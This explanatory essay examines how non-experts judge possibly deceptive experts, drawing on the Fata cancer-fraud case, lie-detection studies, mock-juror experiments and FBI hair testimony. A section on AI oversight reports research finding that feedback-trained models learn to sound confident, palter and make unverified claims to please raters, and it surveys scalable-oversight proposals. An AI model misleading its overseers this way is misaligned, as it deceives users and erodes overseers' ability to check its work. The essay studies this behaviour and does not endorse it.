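# Judging deception by someone who knows more than you: what expert testimony and fraud predict for AI oversight

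## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

People often have to decide whether to believe someone who knows far more about a subject than they do. A patient accepts or rejects a doctor's diagnosis, and a juror weighs a chemist's testimony. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have long studied how well people do this. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence researchers have studied a version of the same problem, because people now supervise AI models that outperform them at some tasks.

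Monica Flagg's case shows how little evidence a person may have when judging an expert. In 2012 a routine urine test showed a raised level of a protein that sometimes precedes blood cancer, and Flagg's doctor referred her to Farid Fata, who owned the largest private cancer practice in Michigan. As The Detroit News' *Whistle-blower* (2015) recounts, Fata diagnosed an early form of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. He put her through three marrow biopsies and prescribed monthly injections at $4,000 each. After ten months he told her she had the full disease. Flagg had no symptoms. When she complained about the tests, Fata told her she was angry about her diagnosis and prescribed a drug for anxiety.

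She did not have myeloma. Fata pleaded guilty to 13 counts of health care fraud and three other charges, and in 2015 a federal judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Detroit Area Doctor Sentenced to 45 Years in Prison*, 553 patients had received infusions or injections they did not need. Some had cancer but got too much treatment, and others did not have cancer.

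Fata was the sender, meaning the person, firm or AI model that makes a claim and knows more about it. Flagg was the receiver, who must decide whether to believe the sender. There was a knowledge gap between them, meaning a difference in relevant knowledge that stops a receiver from checking the substance of a claim. This is different from secrecy, because Flagg could have read her own medical chart and still been unable to check what Fata told her. Soe Maunglay, an oncologist who worked for Fata, read that chart on hospital rounds in July 2013 and was alarmed almost at once.

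### Lies, errors, overstatements and selected facts

Flagg's test showed a protein level associated with a condition that about 3% of people over 50 have. About 1% of those cases progress to cancer each year. Suppose a patient with that result leaves a clinic convinced that she has cancer or soon will. Her doctor may have lied, telling her what he knew to be false, as Fata did. He may have made an honest error, reading her someone else's result in good faith because the laboratory swapped two samples. He may have told her that the condition will turn into cancer, which is an overstatement, a claim stronger than its evidence supports, whether or not the sender knows it. Or he may have misled her with the truth, by saying that the condition can turn into cancer and leaving out how rarely it does, which researchers call paltering.

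These cases all look alike to the patient. They differ in what the test found and in what the doctor knew, and she can see neither. To identify a lie, a receiver has to establish that the claim is false and then that the sender knew it was false. The patient usually knows too little to establish that the claim is false, so she doesn't get to the question of intent.

Maunglay, an oncologist, could tell from the chart that the diagnosis was wrong, and he ruled out a slip because Fata had been following the patient for so long. He found more evidence of deceit when he and the nursing staff objected to Fata's heavy use of one expensive treatment and Fata agreed to cut it back. Maunglay reasoned that a doctor who believed in the treatment would have defended it. This is weaker evidence than the chart, since an honestly mistaken doctor might also back down. Whether a wrong diagnosis is a lie or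 an error hardly matters to a patient deciding whether to start chemotherapy, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the next case, because the threat of prison may deter liars and won't prevent accidentally swapped samples.

### What lie-detection research found

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

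People judge truths more accurately than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, two communication researchers, turned this into a formula, which Levine describes in *Deception and Deception Detection*. It multiplies accuracy on truths by the share of statements that are true, multiplies accuracy on lies by the share that are lies, and adds the two. With equal numbers of truths and lies, Bond and DePaulo's figures of 61% for truths and 47% for lies give an overall accuracy of 54%. If only one statement in ten is a lie, overall accuracy rises to 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47, or about 60%, even though judges still miss more than half the lies.

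Levine attributes the poor results mostly to demeanour. Some people seem honest and others do not, and for most people this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. A small number of very bad liars raise average accuracy above chance. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a series of four meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). This suggests that a sender who seems competent will also seem honest, which may give experts a further advantage. A competent manner is a surface cue, a feature that suggests reliability without bearing on the substance. Credentials, fluency and confidence are also surface cues. Questioning the sender helps when it draws out information that the receiver can test. Levine reports that people who only watch someone answer questions believe that person more and judge no more accurately.

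According to Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people usually don't even consider that they might be hearing a lie. They presume honesty until something raises suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with something they already know. He thinks this presumption is sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it. A rival account treats belief as an informed guess, in which people who lack evidence about a particular statement rely on what they know about statements in general. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two accounts. Both predict that a receiver with no telling evidence will believe the statement. Flagg did have a reason for suspicion, since she felt well, but she had no way to establish whether her doubt was correct.

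In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and to explain how they had found out. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, summarise the answers. Most of the students had learned the truth from other people, from physical evidence, from a contradiction with something they knew, or from the liar's confession, typically hours, weeks or months later. Across four studies of this kind, 82% of the clues people named came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself, although a 2020 study did not find the same pattern. Many of these discoveries relied on an outside check, meaning a test of a claim against a record, measurement or person the sender does not control. Such surveys are limited to lies that somebody discovered.

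In experiments, judges also do better with outside information. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments in which judges who saw only a speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also had relevant background information were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, judges who only watched the speakers scored 51%. Judges who knew each speaker's incentives scored 76% if they also watched the speakers and 97% if they did not, so watching made them less accurate. But incentives must have tracked lying very closely in that experiment, which they do not do in a clinic, because honest and dishonest oncologists both earn money from treatment.

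None of this work tests how well people judge someone with more expertise than they have. In a typical laboratory study, strangers tell inconsequential truths and lies because an experimenter asked them to. In the surveys, the liars are mostly friends, partners and relatives, and the person lied to usually lacks the evidence but would understand it on sight. Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a woman who says she has to study all weekend, and whose boyfriend later sees a photograph of her dancing at a Saturday party. The corresponding evidence in Flagg's case was a set of blood and marrow results that took an oncologist to interpret, so she could have had all of it and still needed someone else to explain it. The 75% in those experiments came from judges who could understand the background they had, so it is weak evidence of how she would have done.

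### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A receiver who cannot assess the claim can try to assess the person who makes it. Most philosophers who write about the problem recommend this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of their approach, agrees with them that settling the question for oneself is extremely unpromising when the experts have years of training. In the standard treatment, *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

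Goldman treats lying mostly as one of several ways an interest can distort what an expert says. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers a harder case, in which the novice has no good reason to trust anyone's sincerity and does not know which experts are biased. Fata's patients were in roughly that position, and his practice shows how a dishonest expert can tamper with all five kinds of evidence.

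An expert's argument consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess. The novice can still follow a debate between two experts, and if one answers every point while the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can create the same impression through polish. Fata did not need much polish, because no other expert was there to challenge him.

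Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views with some independence, as Goldman shows with Bayes' rule. To put illustrative numbers on his argument, suppose an expert accepts a certain kind of claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. If a second expert, equally good and fully independent, also accepts it, the odds rise to sixteen times their original value. But if the second expert follows the first, and is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement leaves the odds unchanged, and so would that of a hundred more like him. A sender who employs the other experts can make their agreement equally uninformative. Fata had a reputation for hiring young doctors with few local connections, and he moved Maunglay to offices where neither their hours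 nor their patients overlapped. An outsider could have mistaken the lack of objections from his staff oncologists for agreement, when they had hardly seen his patients.

Goldman treats credentials as a condensed form of other experts' agreement, but someone can mix real credentials with invented ones. Fata had trained at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. He also emailed his staff that the practice had held a professional quality certification for three years, which Maunglay knew was untrue. Two patients said in News4Jax's *Whistleblower lawsuit stops dangerous doctor* that they had not sought second opinions, partly because of the awards on Fata's office wall.

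Goldman thinks an expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out, and they can matter a great deal. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But an expert can conceal an interest. Fata took kickbacks for referring patients to a hospice, while the charity he had founded for cancer patients made him seem to care about more than money. His patients could see that he earned more by treating them more, but that was also true of his honest colleagues. Economists call a service like his a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder for a novice to notice, because the experts who might point it out have it too.

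The remaining evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman considers perhaps the best evidence a novice has. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse years ahead, but anyone outside on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a car owner can tell whether the engine runs again after a repair. These outcome tests show whether something works without requiring any understanding of how it works. Goldman concedes that the track record is often unavailable, since a juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right before.

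A sender can also choose work whose outcomes make him look good. According to The Detroit News, a visiting oncologist would have expected normal blood counts and a cancer in remission within two or three months of Flagg's first chemotherapy. Her counts would have been normal because she had never been ill. Fata's official record was also clean. Three years before his arrest, a nurse, Angela Swantek, had complained to the state of Michigan about how his clinic gave chemotherapy. The state investigated for a year and found nothing wrong.

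An accident exposed Fata's fraud. On the day of her first chemotherapy, Flagg tripped over a suitcase and broke her leg. The doctor on hospital rounds that week was Maunglay, who had already handed in his notice. He told her to get a second opinion, searched the practice's files for more cases, and took what he found to the practice manager, George Karadsheh, who went to the FBI. *Detroit oncologist who falsely diagnosed cancer and treated hundreds* (Dyer, 2015) reports that Karadsheh had grown suspicious because staff kept leaving. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2009, and it ended within five weeks of Maunglay, a qualified doctor, reading one chart that Fata had not meant him to study.

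### People judging AI models

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that in some domains the gap between an AI system and its user resembles the one between expert and layperson. Here the receiver is an overseer, who evaluates a model's outputs to train it or to decide whether to rely on it. Users bring their usual habits of belief to AI. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI, starting with students who handed in references that a model had made up. It argues that people do not consider whether what they read is true unless a trigger prompts them to.

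Overseers' verdicts also shape the models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the steps. People first rate a model's answers, often by ranking several. Developers use these ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would rate a new answer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. This trains the model to win approval, which should mostly coincide with truth if raters can check the answers. Otherwise, approval has to rest on something else, probably surface cues.

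*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward fluency and confidence and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to sound certain. Its argument is about incentives and includes no measurements, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, paltering and unverified claims rose modestly, by 4.1% and 4.2%. On a second test, set in a marketplace, the increases were substantial. A model can learn to mislead people because misleading answers pleased the raters, even if nobody intended it.

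For some tasks, developers can rely less on approval. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervising a model's intermediate steps works best where each step has a verifiable answer, as in mathematics, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate themselves. Two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show that the concern behind the phrase has shifted from a shortage of human time to a gap in knowledge. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making a limited amount of human oversight suffice for training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used the phrase to mean supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

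*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys the proposals, several of which break a hard evaluation into smaller ones that a person can manage and then combine the results. In debate, another of the proposals, two advisers argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser, sometimes assigned the wrong answer, argues to the judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) casts doubt on whether the existing proposals work for open-ended research tasks, where even specialists find good work hard to recognise. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

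## Mock jurors hearing scientific experts

Jurors often have to choose between experts who disagree. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 American civil trials, 86% of which included expert witnesses. In 57%, the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field. A juror in such a trial is in the position of Goldman's novice. Real verdicts can't be checked against a known correct answer, so psychologists stage trials for volunteers, called mock jurors, and vary one or two features of the testimony while holding the rest constant.

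### Credentials and technical language

Cooper and colleagues started from a theory that people can be persuaded by two routes. People take the central or systematic route when they scrutinise the content of a message, and good arguments then persuade them more than bad ones. They take the peripheral or heuristic route when they rely on a surface cue, such as the speaker's expertise, the speaker's good looks or the number of arguments.

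Scrutinising content takes both willingness and ability. In a 1981 experiment on willingness, Petty and colleagues played people a case for introducing comprehensive exams for final-year students, and attributed it to either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. People with little at stake believed the commission far more than the class. People with more at stake ignored the source and responded to the quality of the arguments. Jurors presumably want to get the verdict right, but Cooper and colleagues suspected that they would be unable to follow technical testimony and would rely on credentials instead.

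Researchers showed a one-hour video of an invented lawsuit to 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, a third of whom had served on a jury. In the lawsuit, a worker claimed that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. His employer admitted that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether the PCBs had caused his cancer. Each side called one scientist to testify on that question.

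The plaintiff's expert, a biochemist named Dr Fallon, spoke either plainly or technically. In the plain version he described liver disease in laboratory animals, and in the technical version he reported "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent, although the plain extract printed in the paper mentions liver disease in humans and the technical one does not. Dr Fallon's credentials were either impressive (degrees from prestigious universities, 45 articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal) or more modest (degrees from obscure institutions, a post at a large state university and far fewer publications). The company's expert always spoke technically and had impressive credentials. The video left out cross-examination, and the jurors gave their verdicts without deliberating.

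| Dr Fallon's testimony and credentials | Jurors | Voted for the plaintiff | Average estimated probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, high | 12 | 91% | 95.91% |
| Technical, moderate | 16 | 64% | 49.23% |
| Plain, high | 14 | 64% | 52.81% |
| Plain, moderate | 12 | 83% | 69.58% |

Dr Fallon won more votes with better credentials when he spoke technically, as predicted. He won fewer votes with better credentials when he spoke plainly, but that difference was not statistically significant.

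The verdicts are much weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues report. They compared 91% with 64% using Fisher's exact test and reported p = .001. Given the group sizes, the 40 total votes for the plaintiff imply 11 from the 12 jurors who heard the eminent technical expert and 10 from the 16 who heard the less eminent one. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of about .18, which means a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five even if credentials made no difference. Cooper and colleagues also tested whether the effect of credentials depended on how technical the testimony was, and reported a chi-squared value of 6.91 (p < .01). The same counts give about 4.4 (p = .035). That is still below the usual threshold of .05, but part of the effect comes from the reversal with plain testimony, which the theory does not predict.

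The estimates of causation also have a problem, because three of the four averages are impossible with the stated group sizes. For example, jurors answered in steps of five, and no twelve such answers can average 95.91. All four averages would be possible if two jurors had skipped the question and the paper had swapped the sizes of the two groups at 64%. In that case, Fisher's test gives p = 0.17, so the conclusion about the verdicts doesn't change.

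Even so, these estimates are the best evidence in the experiment. With technical testimony, jurors thought it 96% likely that PCBs had caused the illness if Dr Fallon was eminent and 49% likely if he was not. Cooper and colleagues report p < .01 for this difference, but their test statistic corresponds to about .02, which is still reasonable evidence. The interaction between credentials and complexity was also stronger here than for the verdicts (p < .001). Jurors' confidence followed a similar pattern. On a scale from −9 (complete confidence in the company's case) to +9 (complete confidence in the plaintiff's), it averaged 6.45 with the eminent technical expert and 1.28 with the less eminent one. So credentials probably did affect what jurors believed about technical testimony, but the experiment provides little evidence that they changed the verdicts. The study had only 54 participants,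 and its effective sample was smaller still because the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to each version and held only 19 of them.

The reason credentials mattered is less clear. Jurors answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions about the testimony correctly, with no difference between versions. If technical language had stopped them from following it, they should have remembered less of the technical version. Cooper and colleagues respond that scores were too high for differences to show, and a juror can remember a fact without being able to weigh it. Jurors may also have been comparing the two witnesses, since Dr Fallon was less eminent than his opponent in the version that gave him weaker credentials.

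The experiment also does not show that credentials misled anyone. Dr Fallon's evidence was meant to have the same substance in every condition, so there was no difference in the quality of the argument for jurors to miss. Someone who cannot follow an argument has some reason to prefer the better-qualified witness.

Later experiments have not found a consistent effect of credentials. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three mock-jury studies with 1,853 participants, who heard an expert explain touch DNA, the genetic traces people leave on things they handle. The researchers varied the expert's degree (bachelor's or doctorate) and gender, and whether the expert had worked on the evidence directly. None of these factors consistently changed verdicts, but how satisfying jurors found the explanation did predict them.

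This does not necessarily show that jurors attend to content. Gittings and colleagues chose to measure satisfaction partly because people can report it even when they cannot tell whether an explanation is correct. In their third study, they tried to make the testimony more satisfying by varying its confidence, clarity and fluency, two of which are surface cues. A juror who already thinks the defendant is guilty may also be more satisfied with an expert who says so.

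Another experiment, *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), showed 136 students a five-minute video of an expert predicting that a convicted murderer would be violent again. In one version the expert had better credentials, spoke more clearly and was more assertive. Students rated this expert's knowledge at about 40 out of 50, compared with 36 for the other. This made little practical difference to their decisions, and they liked the less knowledgeable expert more. The experiment is a weak test of whether knowledge matters, because the ratings differed by only four points.

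### Whether jurors notice flawed research

If jurors can follow the content of testimony, they should trust an expert less when the research behind it is bad. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, tested this with 248 people eligible for jury service. They read about a workplace harassment case in which an expert described his or her own study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, explain how the versions differed. In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, and a woman who did not know which then interviewed them. The other versions each had one flaw:

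- Every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was no control group to compare them with.
- One woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference might have come from the interviewers. This is a confound.
- The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the result. This is experimenter bias.

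Jurors rated the sound study above the one with no control group but not above the other two, and their verdicts did not differ between versions. McAuliff and Duckworth found the same pattern of ratings among 223 people who read about a child abuse case in which a psychologist testified for the defence about how suggestible children are. McAuliff and Duckworth also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the psychologist's study. When the study had no control group, publication raised jurors' ratings of the defendant's guilt, even though the defence had presented the research.

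Jurors may also trust science more because it has reached a courtroom. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes research in which mock jurors criticised scientific evidence less when they met it in a trial than elsewhere. The researchers suggest that jurors assume a judge would admit only valid evidence. If so, admission is a surface cue, and it is unreliable because judges often miss the same flaws that jurors do.

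Even a juror who notices a weakness may not act on it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases in which a defence lawyer cited research on false memories. In one, a 16-year-old had told police that his father dealt drugs, and the lawyer cited a study showing that suggestive questions distort memory. The cited study had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. Some participants also saw studies that differed in whether they were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plan before collecting the data. Others saw an original study, a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies. The final samples comprised 360 people, half of whom had doctorates.

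People thought research was much more reliable when it had a larger sample. In one of the two groups of lay people, average confidence rose from 53 out of 100 for small studies to 68 for large ones. Preregistration made no difference: average confidence was 60.45 with it and 60.44 without. Unlike lay people, people with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than original studies.

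None of these features changed judgments of guilt, which stayed close to 50 out of 100. People who trusted the research more were also no more inclined to acquit. Participants may have recognised good evidence and then ignored it, but there are other explanations. Research showing that suggestive questions can distort memory does little to establish whether they distorted this boy's, so a careful juror might reasonably give a large study and a small one similar weight. Every case also included research favourable to the suspect, so the experiment cannot show whether the research affected judgments of guilt at all. Wiechert and colleagues warn against treating the experiment as direct evidence about jurors, since their participants read brief summaries, heard no opposing argument and did not deliberate.

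### Cross-examination and deliberation

The jurors in these experiments mostly had to find the flaws unaided, but in a trial an opposing lawyer can point them out. In a 1993 ruling, the US Supreme Court counted on cross-examination and contrary evidence to limit the damage if a judge let bad science through, according to *Making Science Clear in Court*, an Association for Psychological Science article by the psychologist Margaret Kovera about three decades of such research.

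Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, studied cross-examination and deliberation together. They used a similar PCB lawsuit, with a Dr Fallon on one side and a Dr Campbell on the other, but gave one expert better evidence. That expert described a rat study with a control group, fairly realistic dosing and peer review, while his opponent described a study with none of these. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers alternated which side had the better study. One verdict therefore agreed with the stronger science, and in that sense the trial had a right answer.

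The participants, 192 students in 32 juries of six, listened to a recording of the trial. All the juries heard the lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half also heard about the flaws in the weaker study. The students gave individual verdicts before and after deliberating for up to half an hour.

Hearing about the flaws had little visible effect until the students deliberated. Before deliberation, students who had heard about the flaws rated the stronger expert's credibility at 4.52 on a six-point scale and the weaker expert's at 4.45. Afterward, their ratings were 5.07 and 3.52. Juries that had heard only about credentials and fees gave ratings of 4.76 and 4.36 after deliberation. The students who knew about the flaws had become better at telling the experts apart, rather than simply losing faith in both.

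The effect on verdicts is harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues report that deliberation made students more accurate when the lawyers had exposed the flaws. When they had not, it made students who dislike effortful thinking slightly less accurate, though this second result just missed statistical significance (p = .058). Yet on a 22-point scale of accuracy and confidence, the raw averages rose with deliberation by almost the same amount in both conditions, from 16.28 to 17.51 with the flaws exposed and from 15.27 to 16.52 without. The reported difference between the conditions therefore depends on a statistical model that accounts for the students' thinking styles.

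Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the stronger science. About a fifth could not agree in time, so roughly as many juries sided with the weaker expert as with the stronger one. This poor result is difficult to reconcile with the individual scores, which were on average well towards the accurate end of the scale.

The recorded deliberations are more encouraging. About 80% of the students' comments on the experts concerned the substance of the testimony, and only 14% concerned credentials, fees, manner and other surface cues. Surprisingly, juries that spent a larger share of their comments on surface cues were more likely to reach the sound verdict. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who had already recognised the better study used the cues to persuade those whom the science had not convinced. That is plausible, but the overall result is fragile (p = .048, from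 32 juries). The cues were also uninformative by design, so they can have helped only because jurors who favoured the sound verdict were using them.

Cross-examination can expose a flaw in an expert's study only if the lawyer has found it. Kovera and her colleagues asked practising lawyers how they would respond to an expert's study, and varied whether the study was sound. The lawyers' plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned problems with research design, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. In Kovera's account, well-informed cross-examination helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group, but it did not help when a psychological test was unreliable or when a study failed to measure what it claimed to measure.

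### Opposing experts

A lawyer who cannot find the flaw in an expert's testimony can hire another expert to look for it. This opposing expert might help jurors tell good testimony from bad, or might make them doubt all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jurors rate the credibility of sound testimony at 80 out of 100 and flawed testimony at 70. If an opposing expert lowers those ratings to 60 and 50, jurors have become more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. An honest expert then loses as much credibility as a bad one, so a party with a weak case has good reason to hire someone to dispute sound testimony.

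Kovera and a colleague had mock jurors read a trial in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Jurors who also read testimony from a prosecution expert were more likely to convict, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the prosecution expert had criticised its methods. According to Kovera, the second expert's testimony led jurors to doubt that other scientists accepted the research, and then to doubt both witnesses. McAuliff and Duckworth note that, in the same experiment, jurors rated the sound study above the flawed one when the opposing expert had discussed its methods, but the difference was only marginally significant.

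In another experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about hair comparison in a sexual assault trial. A defence expert who explained its limits produced more not-guilty verdicts, but instructions from the judge made no difference. All the hair testimony was invalid, so greater doubt counted as success, and the experiment could not show whether the defence expert would have undermined valid testimony just as easily. Kovera does report one clear improvement in discernment, when an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and why it undermined the other expert's conclusion.

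In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) kept the incentives of opposing experts but removed the trial. Participants answered multiple-choice problems from the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and gained or lost 50 cents on each. Before every problem, the experimenters picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money whenever the others answered correctly, and the other earned money whenever they answered wrongly. Both could lie, and everyone knew that the two had opposite interests, but not which expert was which. The competing experts were more honest than game theory predicts.

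In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) then asked who benefits. They split participants at the median test score and classed a problem as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents.

| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
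| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Opposed experts who give reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Opposed experts fined $1 for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Opposed experts whose false answers the experimenter corrects | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Hearing two opposed experts was not enough to help the lower scorers. Letting the experts exchange reasons helped a good deal overall, but only on easy problems. On hard ones, participants earned 12 cents after reading the experts' reasons and 13 cents without them. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. A $1 fine worked far better, even though an expert could earn up to $5.50 by fooling everyone.

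The fine worked because the experimenters knew the answer and could punish every lie. A trial has no such perfect outside check. The experiment was closer to a courtroom when the experimenters corrected lies only half the time, but the results on hard problems were then erratic. Earnings averaged −9 cents with no fine, 43 cents with a $1 fine for lies that were caught, and 14 cents with a $2 fine. A larger fine should not do worse than a smaller one, so these estimates are probably very noisy. The knowledge gap was also narrower than in many trials. The lower scorers included people who had done better than 87% of test-takers, and the experts' advantage was that they had seen the answer.

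### The case for juries

Many researchers think that juries cope well enough. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of long civil cases in which real jurors found the evidence difficult but manageable and felt they had reached a principled decision. Jurors' satisfaction with a decision is weak evidence that it was accurate, just as finding an explanation satisfying is weak evidence that it is true. Salerno and colleagues provide better evidence by recording deliberations, in which mock jurors argued mostly about control groups and doses even when the lawyers had raised the experts' fees and credentials.

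Another defence of jurors is that replacing them with judges might gain little. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, point out that judges may also struggle to understand expert evidence and resolve conflicts between experts. Valerie Hans proposes helping jurors instead, by letting them take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial, and by giving them tutorials on the science. The mock jurors in most of these experiments had no such help and could not, for example, ask Dr Fallon what hepatomegaly meant.

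It is hard to say whether mock trials overstate or understate jurors' ability. Real jurors have more at stake and usually more time, and the theory of two routes suggests this should make them pay more attention to content. But they may sit through days of testimony, whereas mock jurors get an hour of video or a few pages with a single planted flaw. The studies also cover a narrow range of cases, repeatedly using the same PCB dispute and similar harassment cases.

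The experts in the mock trials also weren't lying. They presented good or bad research, and jurors only had to judge its quality, so these experiments are better evidence about overstatement and honest error than about fraud. Only the mathematics experiment gave anyone a reason to lie. Researchers can score jurors only against flaws the researchers already know about, so none of the experiments covers testimony whose flaws everyone in the profession has missed, including any expert the other side might call.

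## FBI hair examiners and two decades of overstated testimony

For decades, American courts accepted testimony from examiners who compared hairs under a microscope and often overstated what the comparison could show. At Donald Gates's trial in 1982, the FBI examiner Michael Malone said that Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. Gates was innocent, and he was exonerated in 2009. Two other men, each convicted partly on the testimony of a different FBI hair examiner, were also exonerated. The FBI then agreed in 2012 to review its old cases.

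### What hair comparison can show

An examiner starts with a hair of unknown origin, perhaps from a victim's clothing, and a sample of about 50 hairs from a suspect. The examiner compares more than 20 features under a microscope and decides whether the unknown hair is "consistent" with the sample (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, 2023). Hairs from one head vary, so the unknown hair may fall within the sample's range without matching any single hair on every feature.

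A marked difference between two hairs can be evidence that a suspect wasn't the source. A resemblance is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many people share a given set of features. Suppose a hair found in a city of 600,000 people is consistent with a suspect's. If one person in ten has hair that would pass the same comparison, 60,000 people in the city could have left it. If one in 10,000 does, only 60 could have. Examiners had no data on how common such hair was, so they could properly say only that the suspect belonged to a group of unknown size that could have left it.

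The FBI and its partners in the review counted three kinds of statement as errors. One was claiming or implying that a hair came from a particular person. At Emerson Stevens's trial, for example, FBI examiner Myron Scholberg testified that a hair had "a unique pattern".

Some examiners also overstated a resemblance by attaching a probability to it. Arnold Melnikoff, who directed Montana's state crime laboratory, told a jury that a head hair had a one in 100 chance of matching a given person, and that a pubic hair had the same chance. He multiplied the two and got one in 10,000. He had no data for either figure, and multiplying them is valid only if the two kinds of hair vary independently. If everyone who shared the defendant's type of head hair also shared his type of pubic hair, the combined figure would still be one in 100.

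Examiners also cited their past casework as proof of their accuracy. In 1990 Malone told a jury that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice seen hairs from two different people that he could not tell apart. But an examiner doing casework doesn't find out where the crime-scene hairs came from, so Malone's tally would have looked the same even if he had wrongly linked hundreds of hairs to suspects.

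### What the FBI review found

The first results appeared in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement with the FBI, the Justice Department and an association of defence lawyers. Reviewers found errors in 257 (96%) of 268 trials in which prosecutors had used an FBI examiner's hair testimony against the defendant. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made errors in testimony or laboratory reports. Courts had sentenced at least 35 of the defendants to death, and 33 of those trials contained errors. Nine of the 35 had been executed by 2015.

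The FBI later added more transcripts to its review, along with laboratory reports for cases where it had no transcript. Cole and colleagues compared the review's results with hair testimony from outside the FBI.

| Type of evidence | Number reviewed | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| FBI trial testimony, 2015 | 268 | 96% |
| FBI trial testimony, 2018 update | 484 | 93% |
| FBI laboratory reports, 2018 update | 1,729 | 50% |
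| State and local testimony in Texas convictions | 58 | 43% |
| State and local evidence in exoneration cases | 99 | 39% |

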